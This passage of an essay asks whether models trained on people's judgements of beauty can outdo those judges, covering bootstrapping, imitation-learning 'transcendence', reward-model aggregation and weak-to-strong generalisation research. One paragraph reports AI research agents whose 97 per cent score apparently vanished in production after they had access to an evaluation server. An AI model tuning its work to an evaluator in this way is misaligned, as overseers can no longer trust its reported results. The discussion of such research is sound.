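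The ellipses are a partial exception. Experimenters used a formula to give each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and colour, and people had 11 days of practice with immediate feedback. Models of these people were more accurate than models with random weights (.89 against .84), so the weights people had learned added some accuracy, but models with equal weights were more accurate still.

More recent work mostly agrees with Dawes. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) compared experts' hiring judgements with random weights in three datasets covering 847 people. The random weights, applied consistently, reliably did better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict court judges' bail decisions. They concluded that a key problem was that the judges seemed to respond to noise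 as if it were signal.

### How large is the gain?

Across many studies, the gain from bootstrapping is usually positive but modest. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, combined 259 task settings from 78 papers. (The 2008 published version covers a slightly different set of 249 settings from 86 papers.) The judges' average correlation with the criterion was .55 and their models' was .64. The gain was .11 for novices but only .01 for experts, whose departures from a weighted sum were more often right (their average *C* was .17, against .03 for novices). The gain was also smaller when judges had to work out the cues themselves than when an experimenter gave them the cues as numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as *G* × *R*<sub>*e*</sub> and caution that only new cases can really test it.

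*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback, since people rarely get it in working life. In the remaining 52 tasks, the models' average gain in accuracy over the judges was .07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .01 to .13. The model was more accurate in 42 of them. Results varied widely between tasks. Students who estimated IQ from inkblot tests were more accurate than their models by .19, while students who predicted attitude-scale scores from interviews were less accurate than theirs by .73.

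Experts again gained less than novices (.03 versus .12). But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected the results from a smaller set of 44 tasks for measurement error and similar problems, the overall gain rose to .23 and experts gained slightly more than novices. So it is unclear whether expertise reduces the benefit.

For beauty, the most relevant comparison is between kinds of criterion. The average gain from bootstrapping was .08 with an objective criterion, such as a stock price or the weather, .07 with a test score, and .03 with a subjective criterion, meaning somebody's judgement. The subjective average comes from only four tasks, and its confidence interval runs from −.19 to .25. In one of them, 22 students guessed which of two bags a series of chips had come from, which has little to do with taste. Without that task, the average weighted by the number of judges is about −.02. The other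 three tasks are two medical judgements and a set of graduate admissions. These results are weak evidence that bootstrapping works less well for subjective criteria, or that it works for them at all.

The gain might plausibly be smaller when judges are predicting what other people like. Suppose a woman gives a photograph a high score because of a dog's comic expression, which no cue records. Her model removes this departure from her formula. But if the criterion is how much other people like the photograph, they probably noticed the dog too, and her departure was right. Judges who share a sense of humour with the people they are predicting will have a higher *C* than judges who are predicting a stock price.

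Bootstrapping can also make things worse by applying a bad rule more consistently. In Armstrong's review of eleven comparisons, models were more accurate than the judges in eight, tied in two and less accurate in one. In that one, 116 interviewers predicted which of 26,197 Israeli conscripts would succeed. The interviewers favoured independent people, but success was measured by disciplinary trouble, which independence would do little to prevent. Armstrong also remarks that academic reviewers are biased against surprising findings, so a researcher who has one is better off with unreliable reviewers.

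### When there is no criterion

LAION's model of image ratings, a weighted sum of the numbers that describe a picture, has the same form as these models. But without a criterion for beauty, nobody can calculate *G*, *R*<sub>*e*</sub> or *C*. We can only calculate *R*<sub>*s*</sub>, the closeness of the model to its raters, and a model can match its raters closely at any level of accuracy. In 1917 a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn, as they did each spring to predict the harvest. By Armstrong's account, the experts largely agreed with one another and a model matched them closely, but the model's scores had little to do with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

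One kind of improvement over the judge can still be measured. A model may predict a person's later ratings better than the person's own earlier ratings do. For example, someone might rate 300 photographs twice, a month apart, with a correlation of .64 between the two sets. If the person's taste has not changed and the errors in the first set are unrelated to those in the second, a single set correlates at .80, the square root of .64, with the person's stable taste. A model that correlates at .90 with that taste would then correlate at .90 × .80 = .72 with the second set, compared with .64 for the person's first set. A model that correlates at only .70 with that taste would reach .56, making it a worse predictor than the first set.

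This test uses the person's stable taste as the standard, so a subjectivist about beauty could accept it. Passing it would count as an improvement in Hume's sense only if the person's stable taste was already good, because the model would reproduce any constant prejudice.

Passing the test may be hard, because a model has to learn an individual's taste before it can remove the noise from it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes AI models that imitate particular evaluators after seeing examples of their choices. The models matched each person's labels only about as well as a rule that always gives that person's most frequent label. They did learn something individual, since they departed from the consensus 12 to 15 percentage points more often on items where the person did too. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses the lens model to study AI systems that are given a list of a real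 person's attributes and answer surveys in that person's place. The systems reproduced the part of the answers that the attributes predict but lost the individual part. A respondent's departures from what their age and job would suggest may be their actual opinions, whereas a clinician's departures from a formula are mostly error if the aim is a correct diagnosis.

Dawes also argues that weighted sums do well where more of each cue is better (or worse) whatever the other cues are, as with exam scores. Pictures may not fit this pattern, since deep shadow can improve one portrait and ruin another. A neural network can learn how cues interact and so discard less of the judge's insight, but with few ratings it can also learn the judge's mistakes. Any model can also miss what Meehl called a broken-leg cue, a decisive fact that the model has no way to take into account. Armstrong's example is a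 racehorse with a broken leg, which a person looking at the horses would notice before betting. Similarly, a person may notice an absurd detail that changes their whole judgement of a picture, while a model may miss it because nothing like it appeared in the pictures it learned from.

Choosing a better judge to copy would help, and Goldberg's best model, at .43, came close to the best possible weighted sum. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best clinicians without the diagnoses. The most consistent clinicians were no more accurate than the others. Models of those who agreed most with the panel did about as well as the panel, while models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. Someone choosing a painting critic to copy would face the same difficulty, because an unusual critic might be the best choice or the worst. They would also have no diagnoses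 to check the choice against afterwards.

Dawes describes a case in which a weighted sum improved a decision about values that nobody could score. In 1974 the Denver police wanted more effective bullets, and opponents objected that the new ones would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped an attacker more reliably than the standard one and was also less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The city council accepted it. Because the new bullet was better on every count, it would have won whatever the weights. This worked because all sides agreed which direction was better on each count. People often don't agree on that when they judge pictures, and one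 viewer may want to smooth away the roughness that another likes most.

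## Can a model surpass every judge in its training data?

Suppose three film critics watch pairs of short films and say which film in each pair is better. Assume that there is a right answer and that each critic gives it 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any of the critics. With 25 such critics, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the critics always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, however many critics there are.

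Real critics probably fall somewhere in between. If every critic misjudges the same fifth of the pairs but is right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest, each is again right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 76.6 per cent of the time, and no number of critics could get past 80 per cent. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each critic is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

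A model that has learned from many judges, like the model of Goldberg's panel, might get the benefit of a vote among them on new cases without the judges having to vote.

### Imitation and voting

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a formal definition of surpassing every judge. Let *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) measures how good the answer is, and *R*(*f*) is the average reward that *f* earns over a set of test questions. A model *f̂* that learned from the experts achieves transcendence if

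$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

To surpass every judge, the model has to beat the best expert on average. It does not have to beat whoever is best at each individual question, which is a much harder standard that Cunningham (2023) calls "super-strong" in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. Both standards require a reward, so they apply to taste only once somebody has chosen a criterion for it.

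Imitation alone can't meet even the easier standard if every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Training rewards a model for matching the experts' probabilities, and with unlimited data the best match is their average:

$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

The model's reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, so it cannot exceed the best expert's. If three critics are right 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time, the model is right 70 per cent of the time, as if it picked a critic at random for each pair of films and gave that critic's answer.

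The solution is to change how the model picks its answers. A language model normally chooses at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature, *τ*, makes the choice more or less random, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If three chess moves have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and 0.1 raises the first move's probability to 99.9 per cent. Because the model's original probabilities are averages over the experts, favouring the most likely move amounts to taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would beat that expert.

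This can work even with one expert. Suppose a player finds the best of ten moves a tenth of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. He plays the best move 19 per cent of the time and each of the others 9 per cent. Given enough of his games, a model will learn that the best move is the likeliest, and at low temperature it will play that move every time. As in judgemental bootstrapping, the model improves on the player by removing his random errors, but it keeps his consistent ones. If the move he plays most often in some position is a bad one, the model will play it every time.

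### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess because it has a clear criterion. They trained small language models to continue the written records of human games from the website Lichess. The models received no board, rules or player ratings. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels.

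At a temperature close to zero, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of its moves that Stockfish rated best from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with how weak players tend to play sensibly until one bad blunder loses them the game. If different players blunder in different ways, each particular blunder is uncommon, and lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to play uncommon moves.

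Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In positions that came up more than 100 times, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. This is plausible, since a better player's remaining errors may come from plans that nobody at that level understands, and a vote among such players can't remove those errors. But the comparison covers only three datasets, and mostly openings and endgames. The two successful models also stopped at about the same rating, so 1500 may have been the limit for a small model that isn't given the board position.

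Variety among the players helps only if they make different mistakes but agree on the good moves. Players who moved at random would be as varied as possible, but they would teach the model nothing.

### Removing critics' errors

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues later called this route skill denoising and added two others, skill selection and skill generalisation. To test all three, they created an invented world by taking a large network of real facts and replacing the names with fictional ones. They then simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, and trained a language model on paragraphs the experts had written.

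Denoising works only if the experts cover the same questions, the test contains only the kinds of questions they covered, and their errors are unrelated. In the experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20 per cent of the facts, yet at zero temperature the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1 it did about as well as a single expert. Twenty experts who know an answer can outvote eighty who don't, because the eighty spread their votes over many wrong answers. That wouldn't work when there are only two options, as with pairs of films or the paired choices that train reward models, because everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer.

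A model could remove many of film critics' errors this way, such as a harsh review after a bad night's sleep. But critics also read each other and attend the same festivals. Some researchers have found that crowds do worse when their members can communicate, according to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, presumably because their errors are then no longer unrelated. *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) reports that professional wine critics' ratings had an average correlation of .60 with one another, compared with .27 for amateurs' ratings. The critics may have agreed more because they were better at perceiving the wine's qualities, or because they had picked up the same preferences from their trade.

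There is direct evidence that professionals share an error in judging paintings. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals and laypeople to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Price gives a criterion for checking their estimates, though it doesn't measure beauty. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority of the professionals put it above that figure only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so guessed low when in doubt. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same background knowledge again for every voter.

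Prelec and colleagues' remedy is to ask people how they expect others to vote, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. For the artworks, this lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50 per cent to about 25. Across 490 questions on art and other subjects, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method can always find the right answer from votes and stated confidence alone, even if the voters reason perfectly. A model that learns only from critics' verdicts has no more information than that, unless it brings knowledge from elsewhere.

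### Finding the right critic

Non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote may fail where a specialist would succeed. Abreu and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that all experts cover the same questions. With two experts, *a* and *b*, they show that transcendence requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here *r*<sub>*x*</sub>(*a*) is *a*'s expected reward on question *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that an answer to *x* in the training data comes from *a*. This means that, on the whole, each expert has to answer more often on the questions where they are the better judge.

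Suppose a painting critic and a music critic are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70 per cent. If 80 per cent of a model's training data on each field comes from that field's critic and the rest from the other, the model is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent of the time. It beats both critics by imitation alone, without lowering the temperature, because each critic supplies most of the data on the field they know better. If both wrote equally about both fields, the model would score 70 per cent, and if 80 per cent of the writing on each field came from the wrong critic, it would score 58 per cent.

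In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1 or 10 per cent of the whole. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better when the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

Professional critics seem to meet this condition fairly well, since newspapers usually have them review the genres they know. It is less likely to hold on the open internet. Cunningham points out that selection fails where the most talkative people are the least accurate, as with conspiracy theories, and speculates that some genres of music or visual art may mostly attract people who are bad at them. Another difficulty is that people who write a lot about heavy metal or opera mostly love the genre they write about, so a model may learn each genre's reputation among its own fans. It could then be good at judging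 which metal album is best but poor at judging whether any of them is as good as *Don Giovanni*.

Selection helps little when developers assign pictures to raters at random. A rater who knows about woodcuts then rates no more of them than anyone else, and if the records don't show who gave which rating, the model can't learn to give that person's woodcut ratings more weight.

### Combining what critics know

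Skill generalisation covers questions that no single expert can answer. One expert may know who composed a film's score, and another may know where that composer was born. Neither can say alone where the film's composer was born, but a model that has learned both facts might.

Abreu and colleagues trained a larger language model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts of this kind, each within one expert's area. They then tested it on two-step questions that crossed areas, and it answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. Training on more varied wordings of the single facts raised this to 37 per cent. The model could already recall nearly all the single facts, so its difficulty was in combining them. When it could write out the intermediate step, such as the composer's name, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly. Abreu and colleagues note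 that writing out this step turns the problem back into selection, because some expert could answer each step.

A film critic might understand how slow cutting builds dread, and a music critic how an unresolved chord does. A model that had learned from both might judge a scene that uses the two together better than either critic could, but it would need to know how the effects interact, which neither critic may have written about. Two devices that work separately can be too much in combination, whereas a composer's birthplace is the same whichever film one asks about. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect the model to judge such a scene well.

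Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model learns an ability that is not present, even in pieces, in the experts' knowledge. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. In painting, discovery would include inventing cubism, or seeing its merits before any critic had.

### What a vote does to unusual taste

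Voting treats the less common answer as a mistake. In chess it often is, but a listener who prefers the less popular of two recordings hasn't made a mistake. If 60 per cent of listeners prefer one recording of a song and 40 per cent prefer another, a model that imitates them recommends the second recording 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and practically never at a low temperature.

Reward models combine tastes differently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda score. An option's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank a startling painting first, a pleasant one second and a dull one third, while the other 45 rank the pleasant one first, the dull one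 second and the startling one last. The startling painting wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. The pleasant one wins 45 per cent against the startling one and all of them against the dull one, an average of 72.5 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks the pleasant painting first, although most people prefer the startling one.

Halpern and colleagues relate this to an old complaint that the Borda rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate. They add that many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. The startling painting would then win both its contests and come first, and the 45 people who like it least would be overruled.

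Neither method records how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that comparisons tend to give too little weight to very strong likes and dislikes, so a piece of music that a few listeners would love can lose to one that many slightly prefer. The final scores may also hide disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models for text favoured one response about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual's choice.

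Reward models can severely penalise existing art. Guo and colleagues found that the reward model HPSv3 gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, lower than the output of most recent image generators. An image-matching model without preference training easily matched the same paintings to their descriptions, so the low scores probably aren't because the pictures are too obscure to recognise.

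One remedy is to poll people with similar taste. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) used 14,000 people's ratings of 100 jokes to predict which of two jokes a given person would find funnier. The whole crowd's average rating predicted correctly more than 70 per cent of the time for people with mainstream taste, but did worse than chance for people whose taste ran against the crowd's. Giving more weight to similar people helped once the person had rated enough jokes to show who was similar. Methods that mostly averaged were best for more than four-fifths of people when only five of each person's ratings were available, but for only a tenth when 75 were.

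Drawing on experiments with music and short films, Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues argue in *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste* that the gain from consulting others depends on how varied they are as well as how similar to oneself. Variety matters for the same reason as in chess, because people who share all of one's tastes may share one's mistakes about what one will enjoy. According to IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, 10 to 15 well-chosen opinions may be enough.

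## Can a more knowledgeable model correct the judge that trains it?

Pooling judgements cannot remove a mistake that every judge makes, because no label contradicts it. A model that already knew something about the subject might still correct it. Developers first *pretrain* a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of one task. If the pretraining text included a lot of art history, the model might need a few thousand hurried ratings only to learn which question to answer. It could then answer using what it learned in pretraining.

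Weak-to-strong generalisation happens when a capable model, fine-tuned on a weaker supervisor's labels, becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned about a future in which people have to train AI systems that understand more than their trainers do. Nobody could test that directly, so they used a small language model as the supervisor in place of a person.

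### A small model teaches a large one

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label fresh examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score is the ceiling, the best the student could hope for. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

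$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 60 per cent. A student that copied all the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

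The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, on subjects such as common sense, sentiment and ethics, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. Recovery improved when the small model trained a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next.

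In reward modelling, the task closest to taste, the models had to predict which of several ChatGPT replies a person had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. Training in stages made no difference. Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student was first trained to predict the text of the replies, without being given people's preferences. It reached 30 to 40 per cent when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which they call cheating because they needed the correct answers to find that moment.

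The "correct answers" in reward modelling were people's own choices. If a student had recovered the whole gap, it would have predicted people's preferences as well as a model trained on them directly. That would be impressive, since its labels came from a much smaller model, but it would not show that the student had better judgement than people. In chess, by contrast, the student could in principle be right where people are wrong.

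Burns and colleagues don't establish why so little of the gap closed for preferences. Perhaps a large model has already learned the facts needed to answer a science question, while a preference between two replies depends partly on who was asked, which the model can't work out from general knowledge. Training the student on the replies themselves helped, which suggests that it also lacked a clear representation of the qualities people were responding to.

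### Knowledge that is already there

Surprisingly, a student can improve on the labels it is trained to reproduce. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the large model can already tell right answers from wrong ones, so the labels only need to indicate that it should use this distinction. Suppose 70 per cent of the small model's labels are right. The rule "give the correct answer" fits those labels and relies on a distinction the student already has. The rule "give the answer the small model would give" fits all the labels, but the student would have to learn it from scratch. In a short training run, the student tends to learn to give correct answers first.

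The training results fit this account. In reward modelling, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples, as the students began to learn the supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, larger students made the same mistakes as their supervisors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

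Burns and colleagues then changed the training so that it also reinforced the student's confident answers, even where they contradicted the labels. Typical recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on.

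Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in a simplified reward model, weak labels can draw out what a strong model learned in pretraining. They describe each output by *d* numbers, and the reward for a task depends on one weighted combination of them. Pretraining has narrowed the search for this combination to a smaller space of *s* dimensions but has not found it. The weak model has learned the combination approximately. Trained on the weak model's scores, the strong model finds it after a number of examples that grows roughly as *s*<sup>3/2</sup>, however large *d* is. If *d* is a million and *s* is 100, that is on the order of a thousand examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The strong model also retains most of what it had learned about other tasks.

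The theorem shows how a roughly correct weak model can help a strong model learn what pretraining had nearly taught it. It does not guarantee that the strong model will be more accurate than the weak one, because the accuracy it guarantees is limited by the weak model's error. If the weak model consistently mistook glossiness for beauty, the same process would presumably teach the strong model to do so too.

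### What the student fails to copy

A student can also improve on its teacher without knowing anything extra, if something prevents it from copying the teacher faithfully. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the simplest case exactly. They divide the supervisor's squared error into a part *I* that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part *L* that it cannot represent, and so loses. If *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, then

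$$\text{supervisor's error} = I + L, \qquad \text{student's error} = I + A$$

The student is more accurate than the rater whenever *L* is greater than *A*. Suppose a rater's squared error averages 5, of which 4 comes from the order in which the pictures happened to appear and 1 from a preference for bright colours. A student that sees only the pictures can't reproduce the effect of the order, so if *A* is 0.5, its error is 1.5. If a second rater also has an error of 5, but 4 comes from bright colours and 1 from the order, that rater's student has an error of 4.5. Equally accurate raters can therefore produce students that differ greatly in accuracy.

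If the student can represent the right answers perfectly, *A* is zero and the student's gain equals *L*, which is also the amount by which it ends up disagreeing with its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to models that output probabilities, showing that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree with its supervisor by being wrong.

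According to these equations, a student model that can represent more will have a smaller *A*, but it will also retain more of its supervisor's error. For example, a model that recognises saints and altarpieces could learn a supervisor's prejudice against religious painting exactly, while a simpler model might be unable to express it. Whether the more capable model does learn the prejudice will depend on how long it trains and on how many examples.

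*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that the right number of training examples can be enough for a student to outperform its teacher. The teacher and student are linear regressions of the same kind, with no difference in knowledge or method. The teacher learns from noisy data and then labels *m* new examples for the student. The student misses much of what the teacher got right if *m* is too small, and reproduces the teacher's errors as well if *m* is too large. It outperforms the teacher only when *m* is between these extremes, although for some kinds of data two separate ranges of *m* work. When the student has more features than the teacher, either the number of examples or the number of features can be the limit that prevents it from learning the teacher's errors.

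The rule that more ratings cancel more noise doesn't apply here, because Zeinalpour and Najafi's teacher picked up its errors from accidents of its own training and repeats them every time. Someone who dislikes all watercolours because they saw three dreadful ones as a child is a similar teacher, and more ratings from that person only teach the student to copy the dislike more exactly.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the student as a filter for such errors. A linear model trained in small steps learns the patterns that explain most of the variation in the data before it learns the minor ones. Much of the teacher's noise lies in the minor patterns, so a suitably trained student can recover the main ones and damp the rest.

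### When the teacher's error is variance and when it is bias

*Variance* is error that comes from the particular examples a learner happened to see. *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is the error that would remain on average across all the different sets of examples it might have seen. For instance, a critic who never notices rhythm will misjudge poems no matter which ones they grew up with.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, calculate how much a student can gain in each case. Their models apply random transformations, called features, to the input and predict with a weighted sum of the results. Ridge regression chooses the weights, penalizing large ones so that the model doesn't fit every quirk of its data. The teacher learns from *n* labels that are right on average but noisy, and the student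 learns only from the teacher's predictions. They study how the error shrinks as *n* grows, a relation known as a scaling law. If error falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−γ</sup>, a larger γ means faster improvement.

If the teacher has the best possible penalty and number of features, no student can improve on its γ. If the teacher falls short of this and its error is mostly variance, a student with a suitable penalty and size can always improve on its γ. If the error is mostly bias, a student can improve on it only in some settings. The student then needs more features than the teacher, and the target has to depend mainly on the more prominent patterns in the data. Unlimited examples labelled by the teacher will not correct the bias alone.

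The possible gain from removing variance is large. The best γ for either model is

$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{2\alpha \min(r,1)}{1+2\alpha \min(r,1)}$$

where α is how quickly successive patterns in the data lose importance and *r* is how far the target depends on the important ones. With α = 2 and *r* = ½, γ* is 2/3. A teacher with too light a penalty might have a γ of only 1/5. Multiplying *n* by 100 then cuts the teacher's error by a factor of 2.5, but cuts a well-tuned student's error by a factor of about 22. In an extreme case, the teacher's error does not shrink at all as *n* grows, and the student still reaches the best rate.

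The student does better here because it smooths away noise that a better-tuned teacher would have smoothed away itself, not because it knows more about the subject. The result also assumes that the labels the teacher learned from were right on average. If a whole culture undervalues woodcuts, everyone who grows up in it learns from labels that are wrong on average. In the calculation, that low opinion of woodcuts would count as the truth, and both teacher and student would score well for reproducing it.

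### Learning when to trust the teacher

A developer can try to remove the teacher's mistakes before training, instead of relying on the student not to copy them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each of a weak teacher model's answers is right. The network uses the teacher's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It learns from questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

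In chess, the weak model solved 6.9 per cent of the puzzles. A student more than twenty times its size solved 38.1 per cent after training on a random selection of the weak model's labels, and 44.1 per cent after training on the trusted ones. A student trained on the same number of official solutions solved 39.9 per cent. Using each student as the teacher of a larger one raised the figure to 48.2 per cent. About 95 per cent of the trusted labels matched the official solutions, and where they differed, a chess engine often rated the weak model's move higher.

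The method did less well elsewhere. With another family of models, the largest chess student reached 41.5 per cent when trained on trusted labels and 54.5 per cent when trained on official solutions. In competition mathematics, trusted labels from a teacher that solved about 4 per cent of the problems raised one student's score from 18.9 to 26.6 per cent. Randomly chosen labels raised it almost as much, to 26.0 per cent.

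Using a trust function for beauty would first require pictures with known correct verdicts. A network trained on one kind of task, such as multiple-choice questions, worked poorly on another, such as chess, so training one on facts and applying it to taste would be risky. There is no similar record of a human rater's internal activity. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

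The trust function in chess also favoured easier puzzles. Hard cases don't always resemble easy ones, so this may be a problem. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, or slightly worse. In art, the easy cases are the ones people already agree on, and training on them would give a model little help in judging the first cubist portrait it saw.

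Another approach uses several weak supervisors and lets the student learn how much weight to give each one. The method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. The student then typically gives the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without being told which one that is.

Agreement is a poor guide when the supervisors share an error. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can solve this problem in general. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give the same labels in both, but the right answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other.

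If someone can supply correct labels, a limited number would be enough to determine how much weight each supervisor deserves. With ten supervisors, there are at most nine independent comparisons to resolve, however complicated the student is. For beauty, the labels could be the verdicts of people who had studied the pictures at length, but the model would then be learning whom to trust by those people's standard.

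### An attempt on chat data

In a recent experiment, AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong student from a weak teacher. The teacher had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the student had four billion. The data came from chat, which is closer to reward modelling than to chess. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 23 per cent. Agents based on the model Claude then worked for five more days, or 800 hours between them, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97 per cent. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods in light of the results, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

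A score of 97 per cent suggests that the student had the knowledge it needed and that earlier methods had failed to bring it out. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production and that the agents had access to an evaluation server. Researchers who can repeatedly score their attempts may settle on a method that happens to suit one dataset and one pair of models.

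### Are people's errors like a small model's?

The more people's mistakes about beauty resemble small models' mistakes about science questions and chess, the more we can learn about taste from these experiments. In one test, Burns and colleagues compared equally accurate supervisors that made different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could imitate it perfectly, the student hardly improved.

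They also made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its opinion to the end of every question. Recovery fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from around 80 per cent to about 5 per cent with the method that reinforces the student's own confident answers.

A student model can remove random errors in people's judgements, though averaging over more raters would remove them too. But it can also learn any error that depends on what is in the picture, such as overrating pictures with bright colours or familiar subjects.

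A good overall PGR can hide this. Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs of pictures and is right about 700. Of the 300 mistakes, 150 are slips and 150 come from liking bright colours too much. A student that avoids every slip but keeps the colour bias is right about 850 pairs. If the ceiling is 950, the student has recovered 60 per cent of the gap, but it still makes all 150 of the rater's colour mistakes.

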